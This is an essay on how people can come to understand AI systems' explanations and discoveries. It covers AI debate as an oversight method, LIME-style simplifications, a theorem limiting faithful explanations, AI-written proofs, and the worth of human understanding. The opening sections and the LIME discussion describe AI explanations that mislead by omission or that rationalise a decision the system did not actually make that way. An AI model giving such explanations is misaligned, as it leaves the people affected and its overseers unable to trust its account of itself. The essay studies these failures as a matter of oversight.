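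An honest prover will lose even when it is right if every argument it can find is unstable. The protocol is therefore better at keeping false arguments from winning than at letting true ones win. Long mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving the mathematical parts of a debate to Lean. Nobody yet knows how many scientific explanations have a stable form. The guarantee applies to what debaters learn over many questions and does not ensure that the winner of any particular debate is right. It also assumes that people judge the final claims correctly. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three further authors found and fixed the mistake.

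### When every step is true

Most of this work assumes that a bad argument contains a false step, but an explanation can be bad even if every step is true. Someone who deduces a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow makes no false statement. To win a debate against him, a rival has to argue that the shadow doesn't explain the height.

The rival can sometimes turn this into a factual question by asking whether the pole's height would change if someone altered the shadow. If Woodward is right that explanations are about what would change under intervention, many disputes over relevance are questions of this kind. The judge still has to find out the answer, which may be hard if the explanation uses concepts she lacks.

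Debate may be especially useful against explanations that mislead by leaving things out. If the bank's AI system cited only the rejected applicant's debts and short time in her job, a rival could point to someone with the same debts and job history whom the bank had accepted. The applicant would not need to understand the system to see that its explanation was incomplete. Barnes and Christiano allow this kind of challenge by letting a debater accept every individual claim and still argue that the claims don't support the overall answer. They also ask judges which of two answers is better, because it is often unclear whether a statement counts as true.

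A debate can less easily settle which of two correct explanations is deeper. One explainer might account for Mars's path with Kepler's laws and another with Newton's. The second could argue that Newton's laws also explain the tides and show how the path would change if Jupiter vanished. That is a good argument for greater depth, but someone who only wants to know where to point a telescope tonight may reasonably prefer Kepler's laws. She knows better than either explainer what she wants to find out, so she has some authority over whether an explanation answers her question, even if she can't tell whether it is correct.

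A judge can also reach the right verdict in a debate without gaining much understanding. The driver learned when her mechanic took a temperature reading, but she could have decided against the first system without knowing why a cold engine needs more fuel. The accuracy figures from the experiments show how often judges chose the right answer, not whether they could explain it afterwards. Researchers could measure judges' understanding by asking them after each debate what would have happened if a detail had been different.

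## Making a difficult explanation understandable

The driver who listened to two AI systems debate her stalling car could reject a false diagnosis without learning why a cold engine needs more fuel. To learn that, she would need an explanation she could follow. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could make her understand just by telling her things.

### Whether telling is enough

Linda Zagzebski holds that people can gain knowledge by believing a reliable speaker, but that they have to reach understanding themselves. When the owner of the burnt house had heard only that faulty wiring caused the fire, she knew the cause but did not yet understand how it had started the fire. Even a good teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it.

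Alison Hills gives a more detailed account, which Kenneth Boyd sets out in *Testifying Understanding*. Suppose that q is the reason why p. On her account, someone who understands why p can do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in her own words
- conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
- draw the matching conclusion, p′, from q′ in a similar case
- give q as the right explanation when she learns that p
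- give q′ as the right explanation when she learns that p′.

Suppose a car stalls on cold mornings (p) because its temperature sensor reads too high (q), so the engine gets too little fuel. A driver who understands this could make a good guess about why a neighbour's car smells of petrol and runs badly once it is warm (p′). Its sensor may be reading too low (q′), so that a warm engine gets as much fuel as a cold one. A mechanic can tell her that q explains p, but he can't give her abilities like this merely by describing them, just as a piano teacher can't teach someone to play only by describing how.

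Boyd replies that some understanding is so easy that a listener gains it just by taking in the words. If a friend says she left home early because of roadworks, anyone who knows about traffic understands why at once. How easy it is also depends on the listener. An experienced boxer who has only fought right-handed opponents may understand how to fight a left-hander after hearing one sentence about which hand to counter, because she can fit the new fact into connections she already grasps. A beginner who heard the same sentence would still have to practise.

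Boyd seems right about these cases, though Zagzebski could answer that the boxer's mind still did the work, only quickly. Either way, the boxer already had the abilities she needed, and one sentence would not have supplied them. A stronger explainer's most valuable explanations will often require background that its audience lacks. Boyd's argument suggests teaching this background in stages, so that each step is easy for someone who has taken the earlier ones. This method will not work for alien concepts, if there are any.

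Other philosophers dispute the contrast between knowledge and understanding. According to Morita, Sullivan objects that knowing a proposition already requires using the abilities on Hills's list. That seems too strong for the later items, because a patient can know from her doctor that a certain gene causes her illness without being able to work out anything about similar illnesses. *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* accepts that teachers can transmit understanding, but holds that the best teaching also shows students how to generate knowledge for themselves.

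### Solving a new case

A judge can use Hills's list to test her understanding without relying on her sense of it. She can put the explanation aside and answer a question about a case the explainer never discussed. The case should have a different answer, since otherwise she could pass by repeating what she heard. The driver, for example, might ask herself what would happen if her own sensor read too low. Someone guessing at random among four plausible answers would get five such questions right about one time in a thousand.

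When a person's understanding of an explanation is tested with new questions, something other than the explainer must check the answers. If a machine has explained to a driver how a sensor affects her engine, a mechanic can test her prediction about a low reading by wiring a resistor in place of the sensor and letting her see how the engine runs. If the machine checks her answers instead, a perfect score shows only that they match the machine's. A student of Ptolemy's astronomy could answer any number of new questions as Ptolemy would have and still wrongly believe that the Sun circles the Earth.

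The judge should also say how she reached her answers. In the experiment with coloured bands on jagged curves, nearly half of the people who predicted the AI's answers well could not describe its rule correctly. Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it, because the explanation may be bad or the judge may just need more practice.

### Simplifications that are strictly false

If the full explanation is too long or too hard, the explainer can offer a simpler one that is not quite true. Scientists often do this. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its temperature T, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract each other. No gas is like that, but the law explains very well why heating a sealed tank raises the pressure inside. Heating the tank from 20°C to 80°C raises the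 absolute temperature from 293 to 353 kelvin, so the pressure rises by about 20%.

Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such models "felicitous falsehoods". In her view, an ideal gas gives understanding because it displays features that real gases share and leaves out others that make little difference. In real gases, as in the model, heated molecules hit the walls harder and more often. At very high pressure, the size of the molecules matters and the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate. Someone who knows this understands gases better than someone who thinks the law always holds.

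Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies the same idea to explanations of what AI systems do. His main example is LIME, a method that approximates a complicated system with a simple formula that holds only near one case. For the rejected mortgage applicant, LIME would try many slightly altered versions of her application, record the bank system's score for each, and fit a formula to the results. The formula might be

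score = 0.6 − 0.04 × debt in thousands of pounds + 0.02 × years in her job

Critics object that this is a rationalisation, a plausible story about the decision rather than an explanation of it. The formula works differently from the system, which weighs a hundred facts, and the two sometimes disagree. Fleisher answers that idealised scientific models also misrepresent what they describe. If those models can give real understanding, an explanation of an AI system does not have to match the system perfectly or work in a similar way.

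This is a good answer to anyone who rejects simplifications merely because they are false. But a made-up story can also be simple and false, so each simplification still has to be justified by what it gets right. The ideal gas law correctly predicts, within a known range, how pressure depends on temperature. The applicant can test her formula in the same way. It implies that paying off £5,000 of debt would raise her score by 0.2. The bank could check this by running the altered application through its system, and if the score barely moved, that would show the formula was a rationalisation.

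A judge can't run this test if only the explainer can compare the simple version with the full one. When a machine simplifies a theory that nobody else understands, people may understand the simple version and not know what it leaves out. They would then have to rely on the machine's track record on simplifications that people could check, or on a rival system with an incentive to point out omissions.

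### A theorem about complete explanations

Some of what a simplification leaves out is unavoidable. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The AI system works on a complex task.
- It performs the task well.
- People can interpret the explanation of its behaviour.
- The explanation is completely faithful to that behaviour.

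Suzuki and Wang measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input, averaged over the cases that arise. They measure performance by perplexity, which is low when the system gives the right outputs a high probability. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of each possible output for any input, to any desired precision. Because interpretability is hard to define, they use shortness in its place. People cannot take in an explanation that is too long to read and remember, although a short one may still be baffling.

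Apart from some comparatively small terms, they show that

length of explanation + average log perplexity ≥ average complexity of the right output

A completely faithful explanation lets anyone reconstruct the system's probabilities. If the system gave the right output a high probability, a short code is enough to pick out that output. The explanation and the code together therefore form a program that produces the right output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

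Suppose the right output is a detailed image that takes at least 5 million bits to specify, and a good system's predictions reduce this to 1 million. A completely faithful explanation of the system then needs about 4 million bits, roughly the length of an 80,000-word book. The inequality is much less restrictive when outputs are short. The shortest program for a text is never much longer than the text, so for a system that writes one-page answers, the inequality alone does not rule out a faithful explanation of about a page.

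Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should expect explanations to be incomplete. Their theorem allows both partial explanations and simpler stand-ins such as LIME's formula. An auditor who suspects that a bank discriminates by postcode needs only an explanation that is faithful about postcodes. All the other conditions can also hold if the task is simple. For example, the short formula d = ½gt² completely explains what a program does when it uses the formula to calculate how far objects fall.

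The theorem is about explaining an AI system's behaviour, not its discoveries. A network too complicated for anyone to describe faithfully might still find a short proof or a simple law of physics.

### Learning from machines

People have learned a good deal from game-playing programs. AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They treated these patterns as candidate concepts and kept the ones that another network could learn from examples and that seemed rare in human games.

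Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set. The second round is close to the test based on Hills's list, because the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar positions without help. But only four people took part and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded any concept that another network could not learn, so the grandmasters' success is weak evidence of how people would do with the harder ones.

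The evidence from Go covers many more players but is less direct. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their moves improved markedly after 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. Some of the improvement may come from memorising what programs play, so it does not prove that players understand why the moves are better.

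Written explanations from language models did less well in an experiment by Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Participants had to choose the most informative test for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the suspects in half. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four provides one bit of information, while one that separates a single suspect from the other seven provides only about 0.54 bits on average:

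−(1/8) log₂(1/8) − (7/8) log₂(7/8) ≈ 0.54

A program learned this strategy from examples, and language models described it in plain English. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned only from practice and feedback, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. They then attempted 15 new problems about circuits, water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, which all call for the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem.

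Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem. Within this group, the experts' explanations improved scores on circuits, but the models' explanations did not. Ai and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result is only a hint. The experts had kept to the main rule, while the models had written longer explanations.

Before the experiment, three language models, two of which also wrote explanations, had rated explanations produced in this way above the plainer templates from earlier work. Yet similar templates had helped people learn a winning strategy for a small game and rediscover the sorting method merge sort. A high rating from a language model is therefore not good evidence that people will learn from an explanation. The experiment is weaker evidence about what AI can teach today, because current models are far more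 capable than the ones it used. The strategy may also have been too easy to learn by practice. Earlier studies had found that explanations do harm when following them takes more effort than solving the problem.

The chess and Go players had spent years learning the background. If Boyd is right, they should be able to learn a lot from a few examples, and people recruited online to diagnose circuits should find even a short rule harder to use.

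### Machine proofs as reading matter

Mathematicians make long arguments manageable with lemmas, results that they prove once and then reuse. In 1984 the logician George Boolos described an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would be too long to write down in the physical universe without them.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how well AI-written Lean proofs use intermediate claims. Suppose a proof needs the same ten-step argument in four places. Writing it out each time takes 40 steps. Proving it once as an intermediate claim takes ten steps, plus about five to name it and refer to it, which saves about 25 steps. An intermediate claim used only once makes the proof slightly longer.

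Aryal calculated how much each proof could shrink if its author named every repeated piece worth naming, and how much of that compression the author's own claims could achieve. He compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Lean's library Mathlib and two human-written research projects.

| Source of the proofs | Compression achieved, all proofs | Compression achieved, proofs without automation |
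|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |

The last column leaves out proofs that call on Lean's automation, which fills in routine steps and often produces repetitive output. Authors can't name a piece in the middle of that output, so this column compares them more fairly. The gap there is smaller but still large. OpenAI's proofs also contain many intermediate claims that aren't useful. Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

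These percentages overstate the difference a reader would notice. Most proofs contain little repetition, so few would become much shorter. Aryal also counts only exact repetition, so his figures leave out general lemmas that each cover several different cases, though these may help a reader most. He did not measure how well anyone understood the proofs.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, found a related habit in proofs written in ordinary language. They asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what comes earlier in the book, and compared their proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% in Heath's proofs. The models' proofs averaged between 375 and 702 words, compared with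 314 for Heath's.

For example, one proposition is that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid proves it from three earlier propositions about ratios. One model instead argued directly from the definition of equal ratios. Telling a model to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

Some of this gap reflects how much the writers spell out. About two-thirds of the proofs by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same route as Euclid's but differed in detail, for instance by citing a postulate that Heath leaves implicit. About 27% took a different route. But when the models cited earlier propositions, they also reached further back than Euclid did, so explicitness accounts for only part of the difference. Li and colleagues suspect that this makes the proofs harder to read, but they did not test it on readers.

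Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that a good proof gives readers a story about how the conclusion follows, including which parts matter most to the argument and which are routine. Citing a well-known theorem helps because readers already know what it does. If a proof instead rebuilds the theorem from definitions, readers have to recognise it for themselves.

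### From a proof to a textbook

Tao divides solving a mathematical problem into five stages. The first three are generating a proof, verifying it and explaining it clearly. In the fourth, other mathematicians digest the proof, accept it and use it in their own work. In the fifth, they give it its natural form, connect it to neighbouring results and put it into textbooks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released three months after Tao's essay, went through the first two stages in weeks, and a team cut its code by more than 99% within days. Tao expects the last two stages to stay slow because they depend on what a whole community does. He warns that if AI speeds up only the early stages, unread proofs will pile up at every later stage, which he calls "proof indigestion".

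Tao also thinks that people can polish an explanation too much. Typing errors and clumsy sentences get in the way, but the signs of struggle that help readers find mistakes also teach them how experts think. As a young man, Tao covered the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers with frustrated notes. Working through them taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. A smooth text may be easy to read but hard to learn from. This fits the advice to test oneself on a new case, since a reader who has met no difficulty may not notice that she can't apply what she has read. But Tao offers his own experience rather than an experiment, and presumably many students have struggled with difficult papers and given up.

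In July 2026 he did some of this digesting himself, on the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials in a point's coordinates to send it to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. In other words, a polynomial map that always keeps nearby points apart must keep all points apart.

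On 20 July Alpöge announced that the conjecture was false in three dimensions. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his post, which credits Anthropic's model Fable and gives a map that sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

This is a certificate that anyone who knows some algebra can check. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−¼, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in another proof assistant, Isabelle, in an entry dated the same day.

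The formulas don't show why the map works. The determinant could have had well over a thousand non-constant terms, but they all cancel. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong found simple properties that account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but they could not explain their coefficients.

Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog the next day, goes much further. He starts with polynomial multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and the same cubic can arise in three ways. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic by taking out t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. So the map that takes each pair of factors to its product sends three different pairs to the same cubic.

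The map still sends nearby pairs to different cubics if the linear factor and the quadratic share no root. Suppose the linear factor is t − 1 and the quadratic has roots 2 and 3. Changing both factors slightly might move the cubic's roots from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.01, 2.02 and 2.97. The root 1.01 still clearly belongs to the linear factor, so the cubic determines which of the nearby pairs produced it. Tao adds a condition that rules out shared roots and also fixes how any constant is split between the two factors.

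A reader can now test herself on new cases. She can ask how many pairs lead to (t − 1)²(t − 2). The answer is one, because taking t − 1 as the linear factor leaves another t − 1 in the quadratic, which the condition forbids. She can also ask how many pairs would typically collide if the map multiplied linear polynomials by cubics instead. The answer is four, since a typical quartic has four linear factors. Checking Alpöge's three points by hand would not have helped her answer either question.

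The pairs of factors form a four-dimensional space, but the counterexample needs ordinary three-dimensional space, so in the last step Tao keeps only the pairs whose product has a particular coefficient equal to 1. These pairs form a three-dimensional space that looks curved and complicated, but polynomial formulas turn it into ordinary space and back. Tao checked this by calculation, using an AI chatbot to confirm some of his working, and found that such formulas exist for only one of the three essentially different ways of cutting the space down. He writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this. A reader who follows him can understand why three points collide, but has to rely on the calculation for the last step.

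## Whether understanding is worth less to a person once machines understand more

Anyone who works through Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample can understand why three points collide. An AI model found the counterexample before Tao explained it, and a later model may explain it better than he did. Whether this makes the reader's understanding worth less to her depends on why it was worth having.

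### What understanding does for the person who has it

Philosophers usually ask why understanding is better than knowledge. Grimm points out in *The Value of Understanding* that the comparison is fair only if both concern the same thing. Someone who understands why a feather fell to the left isn't obviously better off than someone who knows that God exists, if God does. It is fairer to compare two owners of a burnt house, one who understands how faulty wiring caused the fire and one who has only heard that it did.

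Zagzebski answers that understanding is transparent, meaning that people can know something without knowing that they know it, but can't understand something without understanding that they do. A person who understands can therefore tell that she has what she was looking for, which gives her a satisfaction that knowledge doesn't. Grimm notes that critics reply that doctors once thought they could see how black bile causes melancholy. The satisfaction may be worth something, but people can also have it when they are wrong.

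Jonathan Kvanvig argues that knowledge is no more valuable than its parts, such as truth and justification, but that understanding is more valuable than its parts. Understanding involves grasping how the many pieces of information about a subject depend on each other. He later connected its special value with curiosity, because a curious person wants to make sense of a subject and isn't content with a list of facts about it.

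Pritchard thinks understanding is valuable because it is a cognitive achievement, a success that a person owes to her own ability. An archer's hit is an achievement if it comes from skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Pritchard adds that the success must take a lot of skill or require the person to overcome a real obstacle. A visitor who asks a passer-by the way to the station gains knowledge, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. To understand something, she usually has to put the pieces together herself.

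*The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why* (Hu, 2021) defends veritism, a simpler view that only true beliefs have basic value in inquiry. On this view, understanding is valuable because it contains true beliefs and leads to more of them. The owner who understands the fire correctly believes that worn wiring caused it, and she is more likely to be right about the house next door.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm object to veritism, the view that true belief is all that matters, with the case of a fire investigator who answers every question her apprentice can think of. The apprentice believes all the answers but still can't read a complicated new fire scene. If the two have the same beliefs and the investigator is better off, then true belief isn't all that matters. Hu replies that their beliefs differ, because the apprentice has no exact idea of what the investigator grasps and so can't fully believe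 that it is accurate. This may save veritism, but it seems more natural to say that the apprentice lacks, and wants, the grasp itself.

On all of these accounts, understanding is good for someone because of how her own mind relates to the world, and another mind's understanding doesn't change that. The one exception is the value understanding has as a way to reach other true beliefs. If a machine can tell the owner at once whether her neighbour's wiring is safe, she has less need to be able to work it out herself.

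### An argument for loss

The reactions of some mathematicians in 2026 suggest an argument that understanding has lost value anyway:

- Understanding is valuable to a person because it is an achievement.
- An achievement is valuable only if the person is the first to manage it, or the best at it, or if others need her to do it.
- Once machines understand more than people, people are no longer first, best or needed.
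- So understanding is worth less to people than it was.

Understanding may well be valuable partly because it is an achievement, but that can't be the only reason. When a friend explains that she left early because of roadworks, a listener understands without effort or unusual skill, so by Pritchard's standard he has achieved nothing. Someone who learned the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Alpöge's original 17 million lines would have overcome much more, and shown more stamina, than someone who learned it from the 76,000-line version, but it is hard to believe that her understanding would be worth more to her.

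The claim that an achievement has to be first, best or needed is much weaker. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult activity through which a person competently brings something about, and that difficulty is a matter of effort. The result may have no value of its own. She thinks the effort is valuable because it exercises the will and reason, and exercising these well is part of a good human life. On this account, reaching a summit can be an achievement even if others got there first, others climb better, and nobody needed the climber to do it.

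A teacher explains Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes by asking a pupil to suppose that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are the only ones. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives 30,031, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. So some other prime must divide it, and in fact 30,031 = 59 × 509. The pupil then sees that the same method shows any finite list of primes is incomplete. Euclid wrote this proof down more than two thousand years ago, her teacher understands it better than she does, and nobody needs her to understand it. If the argument for loss were right, her understanding would have had no value as an achievement even before there were computers. The same would be true of nearly everything people have ever understood, because they are rarely the first to understand it.

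A weaker, plausible version of the claim is that being first, best or needed makes an achievement more valuable. If so, machines take away only that extra value, and only from people who would otherwise have had it.

Bradford's account suggests a different worry, that machines may make understanding too easy. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) describes students who can get a full solution and a fluent explanation within seconds. Some will only think they understand, but others will really understand, with less effort than before. On Bradford's view, the latter have achieved less. But they can make up for this by moving on to something harder, and good teachers don't make their lessons obscure to give pupils more to overcome. Explanations at the limits of human comprehension are also likely to remain difficult. Slijepčević thought even a professional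 would need several years to read and check the whole Riemann proof.

Machines have taken away many chances to be first. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers that solved or made progress on 372 families of open problems, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, found 16 problems from his own area among them. As for being best, he had already conceded that August, in *Care for a little more AI?* (Duminil-Copin, 2026), that the leading models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks.

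People may still be needed once machines understand more. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a machine that answers the most pressing open questions, asks deeper ones and explains everything beautifully. He thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine would not in itself produce human understanding. He is right that nobody can understand a theorem on someone else's behalf, but this doesn't show that anyone needs another person's understanding. If the machine explains things better than a mathematician's colleagues do, she will have less reason to go to them.

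### Grasping, finding and being first

A person's understanding is distinct from how she reached it and what she gains from it. Suppose a mathematician proves a conjecture after ten years of work, unaware that a machine proved it the day before. She understands exactly what she would have understood if the machine had never existed. She may later lose the credit, a prize and perhaps her next grant, but she will still understand the proof just as well.

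Now suppose that she hears on Monday, reads the machine's proof and understands it by Tuesday. This time she has also lost the chance to find the proof herself, since, as Tao remarked, nobody can unhear a spoiler. Some of the grief in October was about this loss rather than status or money. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she was grieving the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on a problem she loved, rather than the answer, according to Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026). Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on a conjecture in group theory, compared his experience to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton until a company dynamited the site and handed him the bones.

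This is a real loss, and being able to read the answer doesn't make up for it. But some of the pleasure of finding things out survives when others already know them. The Mint article describes a school puzzle that asked for four equilateral triangles made from six matchsticks. Its writer thought of the answer, a pyramid, on the way to school the next day, and the joy of it did not depend on being the first to find it. Research is harder to replace with puzzles, because part of its appeal is that nobody can be sure an answer exists, and because a research group can't easily agree not to look at an answer that is already available.

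Income and usefulness raise separate problems. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal that was due the following week. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who asks how anyone could justify paying for a university department if AI advances knowledge faster and more cheaply. She worries that pure mathematics could become something people do for "the recreational joy of it". This would be a disaster for many careers. But people presumably still value what they do for joy, so Fry's worry is not evidence that mathematical understanding is worth less to the person who has it.

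### Chess and Go

Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, admits that AI is already better than him at almost everything he does, according to Mint. But he compares mathematics to chess, which people still enjoy playing although computers have long been better at it. Most people who play chess don't need to be better than a machine. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, after a pandemic and a popular television series had brought in many new players.

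But this encouraging fact is less relevant to research. A chess player wants to beat the person opposite her, and tournaments ban help from engines, so there is still a human champion. Every game is also new, whereas an open problem can be solved for the first time only once, and nobody has yet found a way to keep machines from competing to solve it. Chess is therefore a better model for the pupil who learns Euclid's proof than for a research mathematician like Duminil-Copin.

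Some people lose heart even in games. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat him. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals kept playing, and their moves improved.

### Needing to be needed

Lee's retirement suggests a stronger reason to think something is lost than the argument about achievement does. Perhaps people can keep working to understand difficult things only if they believe something depends on it. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher warns that automation may break the link between what people do and what happens in the world, in science as well as in paid work. If a disease will be cured on the same day whether or not a biologist understands it, she has lost one of the usual reasons to study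 it.

Nick Bostrom takes this further in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by distinguishing shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which people no longer have practical reasons to do much. Even studying might lose its practical purpose if technology could put knowledge directly into people's brains. Bostrom thinks much of value could survive this, including pleasure, absorbing experiences, activities that people value for themselves, goals they set themselves as players do in a game, and their ties to other people and to traditions.

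Danaher also looks to games, and both philosophers draw on Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978). Suits describes a Utopia in which computers already hold the answer to every scientific question. One inhabitant enjoys research so much that he works on the questions without looking up the answers, as people do with crosswords. But Suits imagines that some Utopians would come to feel that a life of games was hardly worth living, and would persuade themselves that problems solved long ago needed solving again.

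These arguments show that people could lose a sense of purpose, which is itself part of a good life, but not that understanding would be worth less to someone who had it. Understanding could keep its value even if fewer people made the effort to gain it. One contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's release, worried that bright young people might no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the craft.

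### Understanding at second hand

Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Humans with enhanced minds, called metahumans, are so far ahead that no ordinary researcher has submitted original work to the journal for 25 years. Some researchers have left science. Others study metahuman papers in translation, or take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. The narrator argues that this work is worthwhile because it may turn up uses the metahumans overlooked, and ends by reminding readers that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

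Daily Maverick reports that after OpenAI's release, Giovanni Mongardi of the University of Bologna imagined his colleagues as priests of a "Machine-God", interpreting its pronouncements for everyone else. Moradifam similarly suggests that mathematicians used to deepen their understanding by reconstructing proofs for themselves, and may now become interpreters rather than builders.

An interpreter's understanding isn't second-rate just because someone else made the discovery. Euclid's pupil is an interpreter too, and so is nearly everyone who understands anything in science. Most physicists learned relativity from a textbook, and if they can apply it to new cases, they understand it. Chiang's scientists are worse off because even the cleverest of them are often baffled by what they read. They have a poor grasp of deep theories and no prospect of improving on them. Their understanding is worth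 less because it is incomplete, and it would be just as incomplete if they had been the first to read the papers.

Alpöge was between the two roles, because he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and then watched Claude overtake him. In his announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that the proof felt like the loss of a "guiding light". He also described seeing so much of number theory come together, and hoped that he was just one of the first to have that experience. He works for Anthropic, which wants people to welcome such results. Still, he evidently thought that later readers could share much of the experience.

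### What mathematicians say they value

William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* is the best-known statement of this attitude. He wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). Many later mathematicians said similar things in 2026. Peter Sarnak of Princeton told Xinhua that he counts something as a theorem only if people can understand it and put it in a lecture (*Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era*, 2026). Cédric Villani said that in mathematics the conclusion matters less than the path to it (Vanguard, *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable*, 2026).

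The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of engineering but, she said, "nothing to do with mountaineering". A French pilot, Didier Delsalle, landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005, and hundreds of people a year still climb it on foot. Cheng's comparison illustrates well why a machine's success need not make the human pursuit of understanding less worthwhile. It fits the result itself less well, because mathematicians can use the theorem however it was obtained, and those who study the proof may find new approaches in it.

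In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) agreed with Jacob Tsimerman that anyone who does mathematics for personal glory is now in the wrong place or time. He added that those who do it for understanding have much to look forward to. A few months earlier, when Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, he told Quanta Magazine (2026) that truth and beauty are there when you step back, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." Spektrum's *KI könnte mir irgendwann den Boden unter den Füßen wegziehen* reports that Tsimerman has since left mathematical research to work on AI at OpenAI.

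All of this is evidence of what mathematicians value, or would like to value, not proof that they are right. People who work for AI companies also have an interest in playing down the loss, and academics whose theorems a machine can now produce have an interest in saying that theorems were never the point. Mathematicians have not always behaved as if understanding came first. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, writes that mathematicians made heroes of colleagues for technical prowess and for the number of papers they published, and gave ever larger prizes to a few people. Another mathematician, with 45 years in the field, writes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* that over the past century solutions and proofs came to carry more prestige than understanding.

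One explanation is that proofs used to be a convenient sign of understanding, because people could rarely produce a proof without understanding it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes this as a widespread view and wants universities to give credit for what he calls motivated explanations, as they have for proofs. The prestige of open problems may be easier to change than it seems. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that such problems have the value mathematicians have given them.

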